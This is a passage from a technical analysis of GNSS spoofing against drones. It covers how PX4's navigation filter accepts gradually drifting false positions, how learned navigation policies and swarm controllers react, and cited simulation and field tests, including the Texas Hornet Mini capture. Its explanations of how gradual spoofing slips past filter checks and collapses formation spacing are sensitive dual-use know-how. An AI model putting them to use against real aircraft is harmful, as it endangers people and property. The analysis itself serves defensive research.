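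If someone turns satellite navigation on in mid-flight while the signal is false, a drone in automatic mode resets to the false position, which PX4 calls "potentially dangerous". In dead-reckoning mode, the filter rejects the false position if it is far from the filter's own estimate. Neither mode can detect a false position when the drone starts up, because the filter has no earlier estimate to compare it with. The operator has to notice the error on the map and enter the correct position by hand.

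When the filter resets, the goal's position relative to the drone jumps in the policy's input. It may change from 200 metres ahead to kilometres behind. A designer can make the policy pause when the filter reports a reset, but the policy does not usually receive that report.

### A gradual false position

Gradual spoofing can avoid a large innovation because the filter compares each reading with a prediction that earlier false readings have already influenced. The filter accepts the first false reading and makes a small correction. The next prediction starts from that slightly wrong estimate, and the next false reading is again close to the prediction.

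The road example shows this even when the false position doesn't move. Suppose a drone is hovering at 100 metres and the receiver keeps reporting 103 metres. Ignore the filter's velocity estimate, and suppose that P grows back to 1 between readings, so the gain stays at 0.2. After n readings the error in the estimate is

3(1 − 0.8ⁿ) metres

The position estimate is off by 0.6 metres after one reading, about 2.7 metres after ten and nearly 3 metres after twenty. Meanwhile, the innovation shrinks from 3 metres to about 0.3, so the test ratio improves as the estimate gets worse. If the false position then moves slowly away, the estimate follows it with a lag.

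The uncertainty stays low because the filter calculates the new variance, (1 − K)P, from the assumed errors of the sensors and not from the innovation. In the example, the variance after each correction is 0.8 whether the reading was true or false. (In a full extended filter, the estimate slightly affects the variance through H, but this doesn't enable the filter to detect a false position.) A reported standard deviation of 0.9 metres therefore means that the drone is probably within a metre or two of its estimate, provided the sensors behave as the designers assumed.

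The filter may also mistake part of the false movement for an error in its inertial sensors. A small but persistent disagreement between the satellite and inertial measurements looks much like a sensor bias, so the filter adjusts its bias estimates to reduce it. If the satellite signal then disappears, the drone continues on inertial sensors that the filter has corrected in the wrong direction, and it may drift faster than it would have without the spoofing.

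Duplicate equipment helps when a sensor breaks, but it offers less protection against false satellite signals, because two receivers on the same small drone are likely to pick up the same ones. PX4 can run up to 16 copies of its filter and select the one whose data is most consistent, but the copies differ only in their inertial sensors and magnetometers. A drone with two satellite receivers uses one at a time. If that receiver fails or its position fix degrades, the drone switches to the other and resets the filter's horizontal position to match it.

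A different kind of sensor protects better, and separate spoofing detectors can examine the radio signal or longer runs of innovations.

### Altitude, velocity and heading

A barometer lets a drone estimate its height from air pressure, without satellites. But pressure also changes with the weather, which makes the estimate drift slowly. PX4 corrects this drift by comparing the barometer with satellite height, which it treats as drift-free. A slowly changing false satellite altitude could therefore alter the barometer correction, and the two heights would still match.

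PX4's default setting for outdoor flight uses satellites as the long-term reference for height. In automatic mode with this setting, a drifting satellite altitude can cause the filter to reset its height. Using the barometer as the reference prevents these resets unless the barometer fails. In dead-reckoning mode, if either the satellite altitude or the horizontal satellite position fails its check, the filter stops using both, even if the other still looks good.

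Receivers measure velocity as well as position, and the filter tests the two separately. A drone can drift even when the filter rejects bad readings. PX4's earlier guide includes the log of a multirotor that drifted from its hover position until the pilot corrected it with the sticks. The cause was probably a temporary loss of GPS accuracy. The velocity test ratio rose above 1, and the filter rejected the readings.

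False velocity can also affect heading. PX4 runs a set of smaller filters that estimate heading by comparing the accelerations the drone measures with the changes in its satellite velocity. The main filter uses this estimate as a backup when it loses navigation after take-off and the compass appears to be at fault. If false velocity has made the backup heading wrong, the policy may get a goal direction that is off by the same angle wherever the drone goes, even if its position is correct.

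### Tests on real drones

Iran captured an American surveillance drone in December 2011, and an Iranian engineer claimed that false GPS coordinates had led it to land. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) call Iran's claims "highly questionable" in *Drone Hack*. But the incident raised the question of whether spoofing could take over a drone at all. Their laboratory at the University of Texas tested this on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security.

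The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, an unmodified drone about 1.5 metres long. It cost $80,000, according to Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*. An extended Kalman filter combined data from its GPS receiver, altimeter, magnetometer and inertial sensors. The drone hovered about 18 metres above the ground, some 620 metres from the transmitter. When false signals shifted the filter's position estimate away from the hover point, the flight controller flew the drone in the opposite direction to compensate. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from drifting out of control.

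The Hornet Mini's designers had made its filter ignore GPS height and rely on the altimeter, but spoofing could still affect its height estimate because the filter used GPS vertical velocity to predict height. In the last three demonstrations, the false velocity indicated a climb, and the drone descended sharply in response. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* describes the test as the "first known unequivocal demonstration" that someone could commandeer a drone this way. The team's journal article, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* by Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), followed two years later.

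In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) tested whether spoofing alone could fully control a drone that also had cameras and other navigation aids. They transmitted radio signals to popular commercial drones from DJI and Autel inside a controlled chamber. The drones were still vulnerable a decade after the Texas test, but complete control required careful adjustment in real time. Shepard and colleagues had similarly found that it was not difficult to crash a drone but it was difficult to control one precisely.

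It is hard for an attacker to land a drone intact, but a drone can miss its target or hit a building without anyone steering it there. More recent field evidence is limited. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) cites field tests with success rates of 5 to 40 per cent, a range too wide to predict what would happen to a particular drone. The Texas test used a conventional flight controller, so it shows how a false position gets through a filter but not how a learned policy responds to it.

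### What the policy receives

A policy usually gets the filter's best estimate but no information about how reliable it is. Jung and colleagues pair PX4 with a policy of this kind, and their collision experiment relies on the filter accepting small errors. Zongo and colleagues train a policy to keep drones apart in traffic. Its observation lists each aircraft's position, heading, speed, distance to its destination and previous action, but not uncertainty. Other drones' positions come from their own GPS receivers, so interference can affect every aircraft's entry in the observation at once.

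When jamming cuts off the readings, or a sudden jump makes the filter reject them, the autopilot's failsafe can land the drone or switch to another mode before the policy has acted on bad data for long. A false position that shifts gradually may trigger neither the filter's rejection nor the failsafe. This is the worst case for a policy, because the policy stays in control and receives smooth, plausible values like those it saw in training.

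Designers could add the filter's variance to the policy's observation. A policy trained with it could learn to slow down or keep further from obstacles as the variance grows during an outage. Under gradual spoofing, however, the variance would stay low, and a policy that had learned to rely most on the position estimate when variance is low might perform worse than one without the extra input.

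## How a single drone's learned policy acts on a false position

In the design that Jung and colleagues tested, a false position changes the policy's two goal inputs but not its depth image. If g is the goal's stored position, p̂ the estimated position and ψ the direction of the drone's nose, the goal inputs are

distance = ‖g − p̂‖

relative bearing = (direction of g − p̂) − ψ

Researchers still build policies that combine depth images with an estimate of the drone's own motion or position. The policy in *AirDreamer* (2026) steers by depth images, while a separate lidar system estimates the drone's position. The policy in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) turns depth images and measurements of the drone's state into thrust and heading commands. It flew a drone under trees at up to 3.8 metres a second. Either design would be exposed to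 spoofing if it took its position from GNSS.

### A sideways error in coordinates

Suppose a drone is at (0, 0), where the first number is metres east and the second is metres north. Its goal is at (30, 100), and a wall 10 metres wide from east to west is centred on (0, 50). The goal's true bearing is arctan(30/100), or about 17 degrees east of north, and a drone flying straight towards it would pass 10 metres east of the wall.

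If the estimated position is 30 metres too far east, at (30, 0), the goal seems to be due north, so the policy steers towards the wall. The distance input hardly changes, falling from 104 metres to 100.

The camera may not detect the wall at first. *NanoMap* (Florence, Carter and colleagues, 2018), a study of obstacle avoidance with uncertain positions, gives 10 to 20 metres as an example range for a drone's depth sensor. The policy would therefore have only the false goal direction to steer by for the first 30 metres or more.

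A sideways error of a given size also turns the bearing further as the drone approaches its goal. For a goal that is really straight ahead, the bearing errors are:

| True distance to the goal | 10 m sideways error | 30 m sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 4° | 11° |
| 50 m | 11° | 31° |
| 20 m | 27° | 56° |

If the position error is e, the estimated position is p̂ = p + e, where p is the true position. The goal's apparent offset from the drone is then

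g − p̂ = (g − e) − p

A drone with a correct position would calculate the same offset for a goal at g − e, which in the example is (0, 100), behind the wall. As long as the error stays constant, the policy receives exactly the inputs it would receive on an ordinary flight to that wrong place.

A false position can put the goal behind a wall, but the depth image and the goal direction need not contradict each other, because goals behind walls are a normal task for these policies. A policy that hits the wall has failed at obstacle avoidance, which could also happen with perfect satellite reception. Some policies handle the task well. When researchers put a 5-metre wall between the *AirDreamer* drone and its goal, the policy turned the drone to look for a way round. In another test, it escaped from a trap by first flying 3 metres away from the goal. The 2025 policy that flew under trees has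 difficulty backtracking in maze-like spaces, so a false goal behind a long wall might be harder for it.

The inputs can differ from those of any ordinary flight in two cases. The false goal may appear somewhere no training goal could have been, such as inside a solid wall. Or the error may grow, making a fixed goal appear to move. A policy that uses only the current observation cannot detect this movement because it has no earlier goal position for comparison.

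The distance to the goal also matters because, as Jung and colleagues point out, direction alone does not show whether an obstacle is in front of the goal or behind it. If the obstacle is behind the goal, the drone can fly straight to the goal and stop before reaching the obstacle. A false distance could therefore lead the policy to continue towards an obstacle it should avoid.

### Two geometries, two collisions

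Jung and colleagues trained their policy with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm suited to continuous commands such as speed. TD3 trains two networks to predict the total reward of an action and uses the lower prediction, which limits overestimation. The policy flew a simulated drone in AirSim, a simulator with realistic images. It returned a speed and a change of heading every 0.1 seconds.

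In their first experiment, the researchers could give the policy any false position, with no navigation filter to reject it. The simulated drone reached the goal when its position was correct but hit an obstacle when it was given false positions. Finding false positions that caused a collision required knowing the network's internal parameters and what the camera was recording, which the researchers accept would be difficult in practice.

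They then measured how quickly a position error could grow in PX4 without the innovation gate rejecting the satellite readings. They ran this test in a different simulator, Gazebo, without the policy. Over 35 seconds the estimated position moved about 0.00035 degrees from the true one, or roughly 39 metres, which the researchers simplified to 1 metre a second. The paper gives inconsistent figures, in degrees, for each step, with one ten times the other. The total over 35 seconds supports the smaller figure, since the larger would imply about 11 metres a second.

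In two AirSim flights, the policy flew the drone with a position error that grew by 0.1 metres every 0.1 seconds. The drone started 100 metres from an obstacle at (0, 100). The goal was directly behind the obstacle, at (0, 150), in one flight and off to the side, at (30, 150), in the other. The drone hit the obstacle both times, but it reached the goal in the matching flights without the error.

The second geometry is better evidence that the false position pulled the drone off course. A straight line from (0, 0) to (30, 150) passes 20 metres to the side of the obstacle's centre, so the drone had to leave that line to hit the obstacle. In the first geometry, the obstacle was in the way even without the false position, and the collision means that the policy failed to go round it.

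Both results come from simulation, and the researchers never ran the filter and the policy together because connecting them was difficult. On a real drone, the policy's manoeuvres would change the filter's predictions, so the error might not grow at a steady 1 metre a second.

The paper shows one collision in each geometry but gives no success rate, and it doesn't report how often the policy crashes when its position is correct. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Nabil and Song, 2020) describes an earlier version of the design that Jung and colleagues used. The policy in that version reached the goal in about 75 per cent of simulated tests without spoofing. If Jung and colleagues' policy also failed a quarter of the time, it would fail in both flights about one time in sixteen even without spoofing.

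The researchers also chose the direction of the error to cause a collision, and assumed someone outside could track the drone's true position. Interference over a whole city isn't tailored to one drone's surroundings and could just as easily steer a drone away from an obstacle as towards it, so these flights can't be used to estimate how often such interference causes crashes.

### Policies with and without a position input

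*Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2025) describes a policy that doesn't use a depth image. The policy calculates the direction of the goal from the drone's GNSS position, and the direction of a moving obstacle from that position and the one the obstacle broadcasts. A false GNSS position therefore corrupts both navigation and obstacle avoidance, and no camera provides a correct input. In the simulated spoofing test, the drone failed its mission and made an emergency landing.

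*Learning Deep Sensorimotor Policies for Vision-based Autonomous Drone Racing* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2022) compared two policies that flew a simulated drone through a series of gates. One received the exact positions of the drone and the next two gates. Instead of positions, the other received camera images and the drone's orientation, velocity and acceleration. With correct data, both completed all ten test runs on each of three tracks.

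The researchers then added drift to the position to imitate errors in camera-based navigation. The success rate of the first policy fell quickly from 100 per cent as the drift grew. The second policy was unaffected because it had no position input.

This is clearer evidence than the two collisions that a position error can make a learned policy fail. It is little evidence about learning itself, since any controller flying through gates it can't see would also miss them if its position estimate were wrong. A racing policy can work without a position input because the gates mark the route, but a drone flying to coordinates beyond its camera's range needs some estimate of where it is.

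### The same error in a conventional planner

A conventional planner usually generates many possible velocities, checks each against constraints such as nearby obstacles, and chooses the best of those that pass. *Hybrid Classical/RL Local Planner for Ground Robot Navigation* (2024) describes this method for wheeled robots.

With the false position from the worked example, such a planner would also fly the drone north towards the wall. When the camera detected the wall, the planner would reject velocities that led into it and steer around it. The drone would finish at (0, 100), 30 metres from the real goal. It would fail its mission but probably not crash, because the collision check uses the depth image and doesn't depend on the goal.

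Planners that rely on a map can do worse. Many store obstacles at fixed coordinates, so an error in the drone's position puts them in the wrong place relative to the drone. If the error grows by 1 metre a second, an obstacle that left the camera's view ten seconds ago is 10 metres from where the planner expects it. In simulations by Florence and colleagues, position uncertainty became significant at a drift of about 1 per cent, or when the position estimate was corrected by about a metre.

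*A Unified Approach for Autonomous Volumetric Exploration of Large Scale Environments* (2020) tested planners in a simulated maze with increasing drift. A planner that used a single rigid map collided often even at low drift. Another that relied on local maps had no collisions until the drift became severe, and it still completed 80 per cent of the severe-drift runs. "Moderate" drift in these tests was about 0.6 metres of position error per 100 metres flown. If the drone flew at 5 metres a second, the error in the Jung experiment would reach 20 metres over the same distance, so even the better planner's results may not carry over to spoofing.

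*Teach-Repeat-Replan* (2019) illustrates how a drone following a stored route can hit a mapped obstacle when its position estimate drifts and no correction arrives in time. The drone follows the route correctly according to its own estimate, but its true path is off to one side. Checking the route against current sensor data can prevent this. The local planner in *An Open-Source System for Vision-Based Micro-Aerial Vehicle Mapping, Planning, and Flight* (2018) does so for every route it receives, and the drone returned safely even though its map was drifting.

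A learned policy that keeps no map has no stored obstacles to misplace when its position is false, so it might avoid a collision that a map-based planner would not. The fairest conventional comparison for the policy in the Jung experiment is a planner that also uses only current depth data.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of learned and conventional planners given a false position. *FlightBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested three learned methods against three conventional ones, but varied the obstacles, flight speed and delays. In the hardest maze, the learned methods succeeded in 30 to 50 per cent of runs and the conventional ones in 20 to 60 per cent, so neither group was clearly better. *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards* (2026) varied how predictably hazards moved and how much of them the planner could detect. Conventional planners did better with predictable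 hazards and learned policies did better with random ones. He and colleagues flew their policy and a conventional PX4 planner on the same drone, with an ordinary position estimate, and both got round a tree to the goal.

The claim that learned policies are more likely than conventional planners to crash because of a false position is therefore an inference from how the two kinds of controller work and from evidence on other kinds of error. The claim covers only crashes, since any controller will fly to the wrong place if it steers by a false position and has no other way to find the goal.

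### How the network weighs the image against the goal

An engineer can make a conventional planner's collision check override the goal, but a learned policy uses one network both to avoid collisions and to reach the goal, and its trained weights determine the balance between them. Jung and colleagues argue that the goal inputs have a relatively large influence because they enter near the end of the network, after several layers have processed the image, but they didn't measure that influence.

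He et al. used Shapley values to measure how much each input contributed to the outputs of their own learned policy. Shapley values divide an output among the inputs according to how much each one changes the result, averaged over different combinations of the others. Across 2,858 steps from 20 simulated flights, features from the depth image contributed most to forward speed, and the angle to the goal contributed most to steering.

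This suggests that a false goal direction would mainly affect where the drone turns, while the image could still make it slow down near an obstacle. But the cause of the turns changed even within one flight. At the start, the drone turned right because of the angle to the goal. At step 53 it turned right again, mostly because of the edge of a large stone in the image.

A designer therefore can't use an average to predict which input will dominate near a particular obstacle. He and colleagues also caution that Shapley values do not explain how a network combines its inputs. They measured only flights with correct positions. A designer who wants to know how the policy responds to a false goal beside a wall has to test that case, and there are very many possible cases.

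### Inputs outside the training range

He and colleagues trained their policy with goals 70 metres from the take-off point. If a navigation filter reset to a false position several kilometres away, the distance input would be dozens of times larger than any in training. The network would still return a speed and a turn rate, but its training gives no reason to expect those commands to be sensible. A conventional planner can calculate a direction to a goal 5 kilometres away in the same way as for one 50 metres away. It would also send the drone the wrong way, but its collision check would work as before.

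Yu and colleagues show that a small mismatch between training and test conditions can greatly reduce a policy's success rate. Their simulation had a delay of about 45 milliseconds between parts of the drone's software, and they tested two reinforcement learning policies in it on a difficult course. Training with random delays of 25 to 50 milliseconds, rather than with no delays, raised the success rate from 30 to 90 per cent for one policy and from zero to 50 per cent for the other.

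These figures show that a policy can fail because conditions differ slightly from those in its training, and that adding the difference to training can help. They measure the effect of a delay rather than a false position, so they don't give a crash rate for spoofing. Zongo and colleagues applied the same approach to false positions, training a policy to cope with GPS degradation and spoofing. It kept simulated drones apart better than a baseline policy did.

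A policy of this kind also gives no warning when its inputs are unlike those in its training, because it returns a command in the same format either way. A planner, by contrast, can report that it found no safe velocity, and its designer can make the drone stop when that happens. Other parts of the trained system may show signs of trouble. Panda and Guo found that their critic, the network that estimates future reward, gave persistently low values after spoofing began, but the policy did not use those values.

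A conventional safety check added to a learned policy can fail if it relies on the same bad positions as the policy. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated drone traffic with position errors of up to 60 metres. Their policy had learned from accurate positions to keep aircraft at least 100 metres apart. With degraded positions, two drones on a collision course could appear safely separated.

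The researchers calculated the most dangerous arrangement of aircraft consistent with the reported positions. Using it in a hand-designed check that could override the policy's speed commands made almost no difference to safety. Giving it to the policy as its observation reduced near collisions by 90 per cent, so the learned behaviour was still useful when the policy received cautious inputs.

The result may not apply to obstacles such as walls or trees. In the traffic simulation, every measurement of a neighbour's position could be wrong, so the check had no reliable data. A drone with a depth camera can measure its distance to a wall directly, so a check that uses this measurement would still work under GNSS spoofing.

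## How false positions and false time spread through a formation

Drones in a formation often calculate their spacing from the positions they broadcast to one another. A false position affects the formation differently depending on whether all the drones share the same error.

### Common and differential error

Suppose drone 1 is at p₁ and drone 2 is at p₂, and their position estimates are wrong by e₁ and e₂. Drone 1 calculates drone 2's relative position as

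(p₂ + e₂) − (p₁ + e₁) = (p₂ − p₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

The perceived spacing is the true spacing plus the difference between the two errors.

An error that both drones share cancels out when they calculate the spacing between them. If every drone in a formation estimates its position 30 metres too far east, each one flies 30 metres west of its planned path, because that is where its estimated position matches the plan. The formation keeps its shape but flies off course. The drones can't discover this by checking their spacing, because the spacing is correct.

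A differential error does not cancel out. Suppose drone 1 should follow 10 metres behind drone 2, and drone 2 reports a position 8 metres ahead of its true one. Drone 1 calculates a gap of 18 metres and closes up until the calculated gap is 10 metres again, which leaves a true gap of 2 metres. If the error points the other way, drone 1 calculates a gap of 2 metres and drops back until the true gap is 18 metres.

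Drone 2 can also close the gap itself. If it follows a stored route, it drops back 8 metres until its false position matches the route, and the true gap shrinks to 2 metres without any lasting change in drone 1's position. The risk is highest while both drones are correcting, because drone 1 speeds up as drone 2 slows down. If their combined overshoot reaches 2 metres, they collide.

Even when all the receivers share the same error, the drones' position errors can differ for a time, because each drone has its own navigation filter. If false signals shift every receiver by 30 metres and one drone's filter accepts the new position two seconds before its neighbour's does, their errors differ by 30 metres during those two seconds. Gradual spoofing distorts the formation less. At 1 metre a second, the rate that Jung and colleagues used, a three-second lag between two filters makes their errors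 differ by 3 metres.

### One transmitter, one reported position

Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues (2011), in *On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks*, proved that all the receivers captured by a single spoofing transmitter compute the same position, wherever they really are. A single transmitter therefore can't shift every drone in a formation by the same amount and leave the spacing intact.

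False signals from one antenna travel together, so the differences between their arrival times are the same at every drone. A drone 10 metres further from the antenna receives them all about 33 nanoseconds later, which changes its computed time but not its computed position.

If L is the false position, drone 1's error is L − p₁ and drone 2's is L − p₂. The differential error is then

e₂ − e₁ = −(p₂ − p₁)

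The difference between the two drones' errors is exactly the opposite of their true spacing, so the perceived spacing is zero. Suppose L is 5 kilometres away and the drones are 10 metres apart. Both errors are about 5 kilometres, and they differ by no more than 10 metres, which looks like a common error with a little noise. But that small difference removes the entire 10 metres of spacing from the drones' observations.

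Tippenhauer and colleagues assumed that the false signals reach every receiver and that no genuine ones interfere. They tested single receivers in the laboratory but did not fly a formation. In the air, noise and reflections would probably leave the reported positions slightly apart. Shifting a formation while preserving its spacing requires several transmitters in particular places, and each additional receiver leaves fewer places that work. One ordinary spoofer that captures a formation is therefore more likely to collapse its apparent spacing than to preserve it. The Ukrainian phones, watches and cars that all reported being in Peru fit this pattern, although nobody has published neighbouring devices' exact coordinates.

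A controller that keeps drones apart would respond to the collapse of their reported positions to a single point by pushing them away from each other. At zero distance the controller has no direction in which to push, so small errors would determine where each drone goes. Moving apart wouldn't help, because the receivers would keep reporting the same place. Inertial sensors would register the movement for a while, but the filter would keep pulling the position estimate back to that place. In open air, this would probably scatter the formation. Near buildings, or with other drones close by on all sides, it could cause a collision.

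For a learned policy, the collapse is also a clear case of distribution shift. Several drones cannot occupy the same point, so a simulator that models collisions would never produce an observation that places them there. A false goal, by contrast, can look like an ordinary goal.

### When interference reaches only part of a formation

Interference doesn't always affect every drone equally. In October 2018, 46 of 100 drones fell during a light show over Victoria Harbour in Hong Kong. McCarthy, Zheng and Tsang, in *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming*, put the damage at HK$1 million (US$127,500) or more. The date comes from RNT Foundation's repost of their article. Organisers blamed GPS interference, and an initial police investigation ruled out hacking, according to South China Morning Post's *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*.

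Anthony Lau, executive director of the Hong Kong Tourism Board, said the drones had technology to direct them back to their take-off point, but the signals were so strong that many "just dropped from the air". A drone needs a position fix to return to a stored point, and jamming removes that fix. Losing position doesn't explain why the drones fell instead of drifting or landing, since their motors don't need satellites. Lau gave no further technical detail.

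A similar failure occurred in Sydney on 25 May 2026, when 89 of about 1,000 drones came down during a show, most of them in the water. The operator, SkyMagic, told SBS News that an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency" had reduced the accuracy of the drones' positions (*The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*). Some drones began failsafe landings. Others reached the virtual boundary around the show, shut down as programmed, and fell. SkyMagic did not say that anyone had jammed the signals.

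In both shows, many drones stayed in the air while others nearby lost their way. Neither account mentions one drone's false position causing another to crash, and the drones were following choreography rather than a learned policy. The incidents are evidence that a formation can be partly affected, but not that errors spread through it.

False positions could also mislead drones that have not been spoofed. Suppose a spoofer captures four drones in a formation of ten and makes them report a place 5 kilometres away. To the other six, those four would seem to have left. Many policies take in only the nearest neighbours, or those within a set range. The traffic policy of Zongo and colleagues, for example, receives up to five aircraft within 500 metres. A captured drone 10 metres away would be missing from that observation, so the policy would not steer away from it. A controller that tries to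 hold the group together could instead chase the missing drones towards their reported position, unless its designer had limited the distance over which it responds.

Jamming can distort a formation without any false signal. Drones that lose their satellite position continue on inertial sensors, and each drifts differently. If two drones' uncorrected acceleration errors differ by 0.05 m/s², their relative position error reaches 8 metres after 18 seconds. If they differ by 0.005 m/s², it takes 57 seconds. In a formation with 10-metre spacing, an 8-metre error could leave a true gap of 2 metres, much as in the spoofing example.

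### How one false position makes other drones collide

A much smaller error on a single drone can also cause problems. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) shifted one drone's reported position by 5 or 10 metres in simulation and looked for collisions among the others.

They tested two hand-written controllers in SwarmLab, a swarm simulator. Each controller calculates one velocity for moving the drones towards their destination or through the area they are exploring, one for avoiding collisions, and one for holding the group together, then adds them up. The Vicsek controller, published in 2018, mainly matches the drones' velocities, and its developers flew it on 30 real drones. The Olfati-Saber controller, from 2002, treats drones and obstacles as if they attracted and repelled one another.

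In an example with five drones and the Vicsek controller, one drone's false position makes another drone crash. Drone 5 is about to pass an obstacle on the right. Drone 4's position is false, so it appears to be further from drone 5 than the formation allows. The controller adds a velocity that pulls drone 5 towards drone 4. Combined with the controller's other velocities, this outweighs the velocity that would have taken drone 5 round the obstacle, so drone 5 hits it, while drone 4 doesn't crash.

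The researchers ran 100 missions for each combination of controller, group size and error. The Vicsek group flew 233.5 metres to a destination, with one obstacle about halfway. The Olfati-Saber group explored an area 300 metres square with 14 obstacles. Each mission lasted about two minutes, and none ended in a collision when all positions were correct.

For each mission, a search program tried different ways of falsifying one drone's position until it found a failure or ended the search without one. A failure meant that another drone collided with something or stopped making progress, not counting crashes that the spoofed drone caused directly. The table gives the share of missions in which the program found a failure.

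| Controller | Position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

The averages are 60.2 per cent for Vicsek and 86.5 per cent for Olfati-Saber. The false positions that caused failures lasted about 8 seconds on average with Vicsek and just over 1 second with Olfati-Saber.

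With Vicsek, drones collided only with the obstacle, but with Olfati-Saber they also hit each other. In one case, a drone moved towards the apparent position of the drone with the false reading and became trapped between an obstacle and its neighbours, and another drone then ran into it. In a second case, a drone following the false position swerved round an obstacle and crossed the path of a drone exploring nearby.

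These percentages come from a search for the worst case, so they are not crash probabilities. Most false positions would not have caused a collision. With five drones, a 10-metre error and the Vicsek controller, an earlier version of the search program found failures in 49 per cent of missions, while random guessing found them in 8 per cent, even with many attempts per mission. Interference not tailored to a particular flight is closer to the random case, and its chance of causing a collision in any one flight would be lower than that 8 per cent.

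The results also depend on how good the search is. The earlier program found no failures with Olfati-Saber, the controller that later failed in 86.5 per cent of missions. A designer whose tests find no failures therefore can't conclude that the swarm is safe.

The two controllers are hard to compare because they flew different missions, one with a single obstacle and the other with 14. The effect of group size is also hard to interpret. Yao and colleagues attribute it to density, since larger groups started in the same space, leaving the drones less room to avoid each other. But a larger group also gives the program more pairs of drones to try, so it would probably find more failures even if each pair were no more vulnerable.

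Real conditions would differ from the simulation in other ways. The researchers added a constant error to the simulated GPS reading, left out wind and sensor noise, and assumed that the false signals reached only one drone. Targeting a single drone is difficult in a tight formation, and a stronger transmitter that captured several would tend to make their reported positions coincide. But the simulated errors were about the size of ordinary GPS errors, so Yao and colleagues recommend that developers allow for sensor noise when they balance a controller's aims.

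Some multi-robot systems compare messages to find a member that sends different information to different neighbours. This doesn't identify a drone with a false satellite position, because that drone sends the same false information to all of its neighbours.

### What carries over to learned controllers

Yao and colleagues did not test a learned controller, but the spacing formula still applies to one because it describes the controller's input. If a learned policy receives neighbours' positions by radio, an 8-metre differential error changes its observation by 8 metres, just as it would for a hand-written controller.

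The conflict between keeping a group together and avoiding collisions may also carry over to learned policies. Designers usually reward a policy for each aim, and during training it learns a balance that works when positions are correct. This training does not teach it to allow for false positions from neighbours, or to give up the formation sooner when an obstacle is near. The relay policies described earlier, which must preserve radio links between drones, could be vulnerable in this way because a relay's neighbours would tend to follow it if it appeared too far away.

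The percentages do not apply to learned policies. A hand-written controller adds up velocities, so its designer can calculate how it will respond to an apparent gap. A neural network could respond more weakly or more strongly to a distant neighbour, and its response could change near an obstacle. Its behaviour depends on the reward, the training flights and the network, so a learned policy might do better or worse than Vicsek or Olfati-Saber.

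Sensors matter as much as the type of controller. In the simulations, both controllers avoided collisions using GPS positions alone. A learned policy with a depth camera could still detect the obstacle that drone 5 hit. It would be less able to avoid a neighbour outside the camera's view, unless it could sense other drones directly.

The closest evidence from a learned policy comes from the traffic simulation of Zongo and colleagues. Each drone followed a fixed route and could only change its speed. At each one-second step, its observation had a set chance of being false, with position errors of up to 60 metres along each axis. Drones using a policy trained on correct positions had almost no near collisions (passes within 100 metres) when up to about 25 per cent of observations were false. Near collisions rose steeply above that level, to about 18 per simulated episode when 95 per cent of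 observations were false.

This suggests that an ordinary learned policy can tolerate an occasional false position, because the next correct one arrives a second or so later. Real spoofing usually lasts longer and keeps shifting the reported position in the same direction. Zongo and colleagues left such persistent errors out of their simulation, and they expect the advantage of their specially trained policy to shrink as errors become more persistent.

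The traffic policy also had no reward for staying close to other aircraft, so although it could misjudge a gap, its training didn't encourage it to follow a neighbour that seemed to be moving away. The simulation therefore can't show whether the chain of events that Yao and colleagues found would occur in a learned formation. Researchers would need to run a similar search on a policy trained to hold formation.

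### Why a formation needs a shared clock

In a moving formation, an error in time becomes an error in position.

Suppose a neighbour sends its position p, its velocity v and the time s at which they were correct. A drone that reads the message at time t can estimate the neighbour's current position as

p + v(t − s)

If the receiving drone's clock is wrong by δ₁ and the sender's by δ₂, the receiver's estimate of the sender's position is off by v(δ₁ − δ₂). A clock error that both drones share therefore cancels out, as a common position error does.

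At 20 metres a second, a clock difference of 0.25 seconds misplaces the neighbour by 5 metres. If two drones are meant to fly 10 metres apart, one behind the other, and the rear drone's clock is fast, it places the front drone 5 metres too far ahead and closes the true gap to 5 metres. If its clock is slow, it falls back until the gap is 15 metres. The same error does less harm when drones fly side by side, because the neighbour seems to be 5 metres further forward but no closer.

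In some swarms, the drones share their entire planned flight paths, with a time for every point. Each drone checks that its path doesn't put it in the same place as another drone at the same moment. Suppose two paths cross and the second drone plans to pass the crossing 0.25 seconds after the first. If the second drone's clock is 0.25 seconds fast, both drones arrive together, although each is following a plan that passed the check.

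*Decentralized Multi-Agent Planning for Multirotors* (2023) explicitly assumes that all clocks agree and that every drone can locate itself and the others perfectly. GNSS interference can break both assumptions. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), each drone broadcasts the region it could reach within a short period, and the others check whether it overlaps with their own. Each message is useful only during that period. The drones set their clocks from GPS when they start up, so a false time then could make a drone discard current messages or accept expired ones for the rest of the flight. False time that began later would not affect a clock set only once.

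Other swarms don't need satellite time. The drones in *EGO-Swarm* (2020) synchronise their timestamps over their own radio network, and those in *Decentralized Spatial-Temporal Trajectory Planning for Multicopter Swarms* (2021) do so on demand over the network they use to share flight paths. False GNSS time can't disturb these clocks directly, but the swarm depends on its radio links to keep them synchronised.

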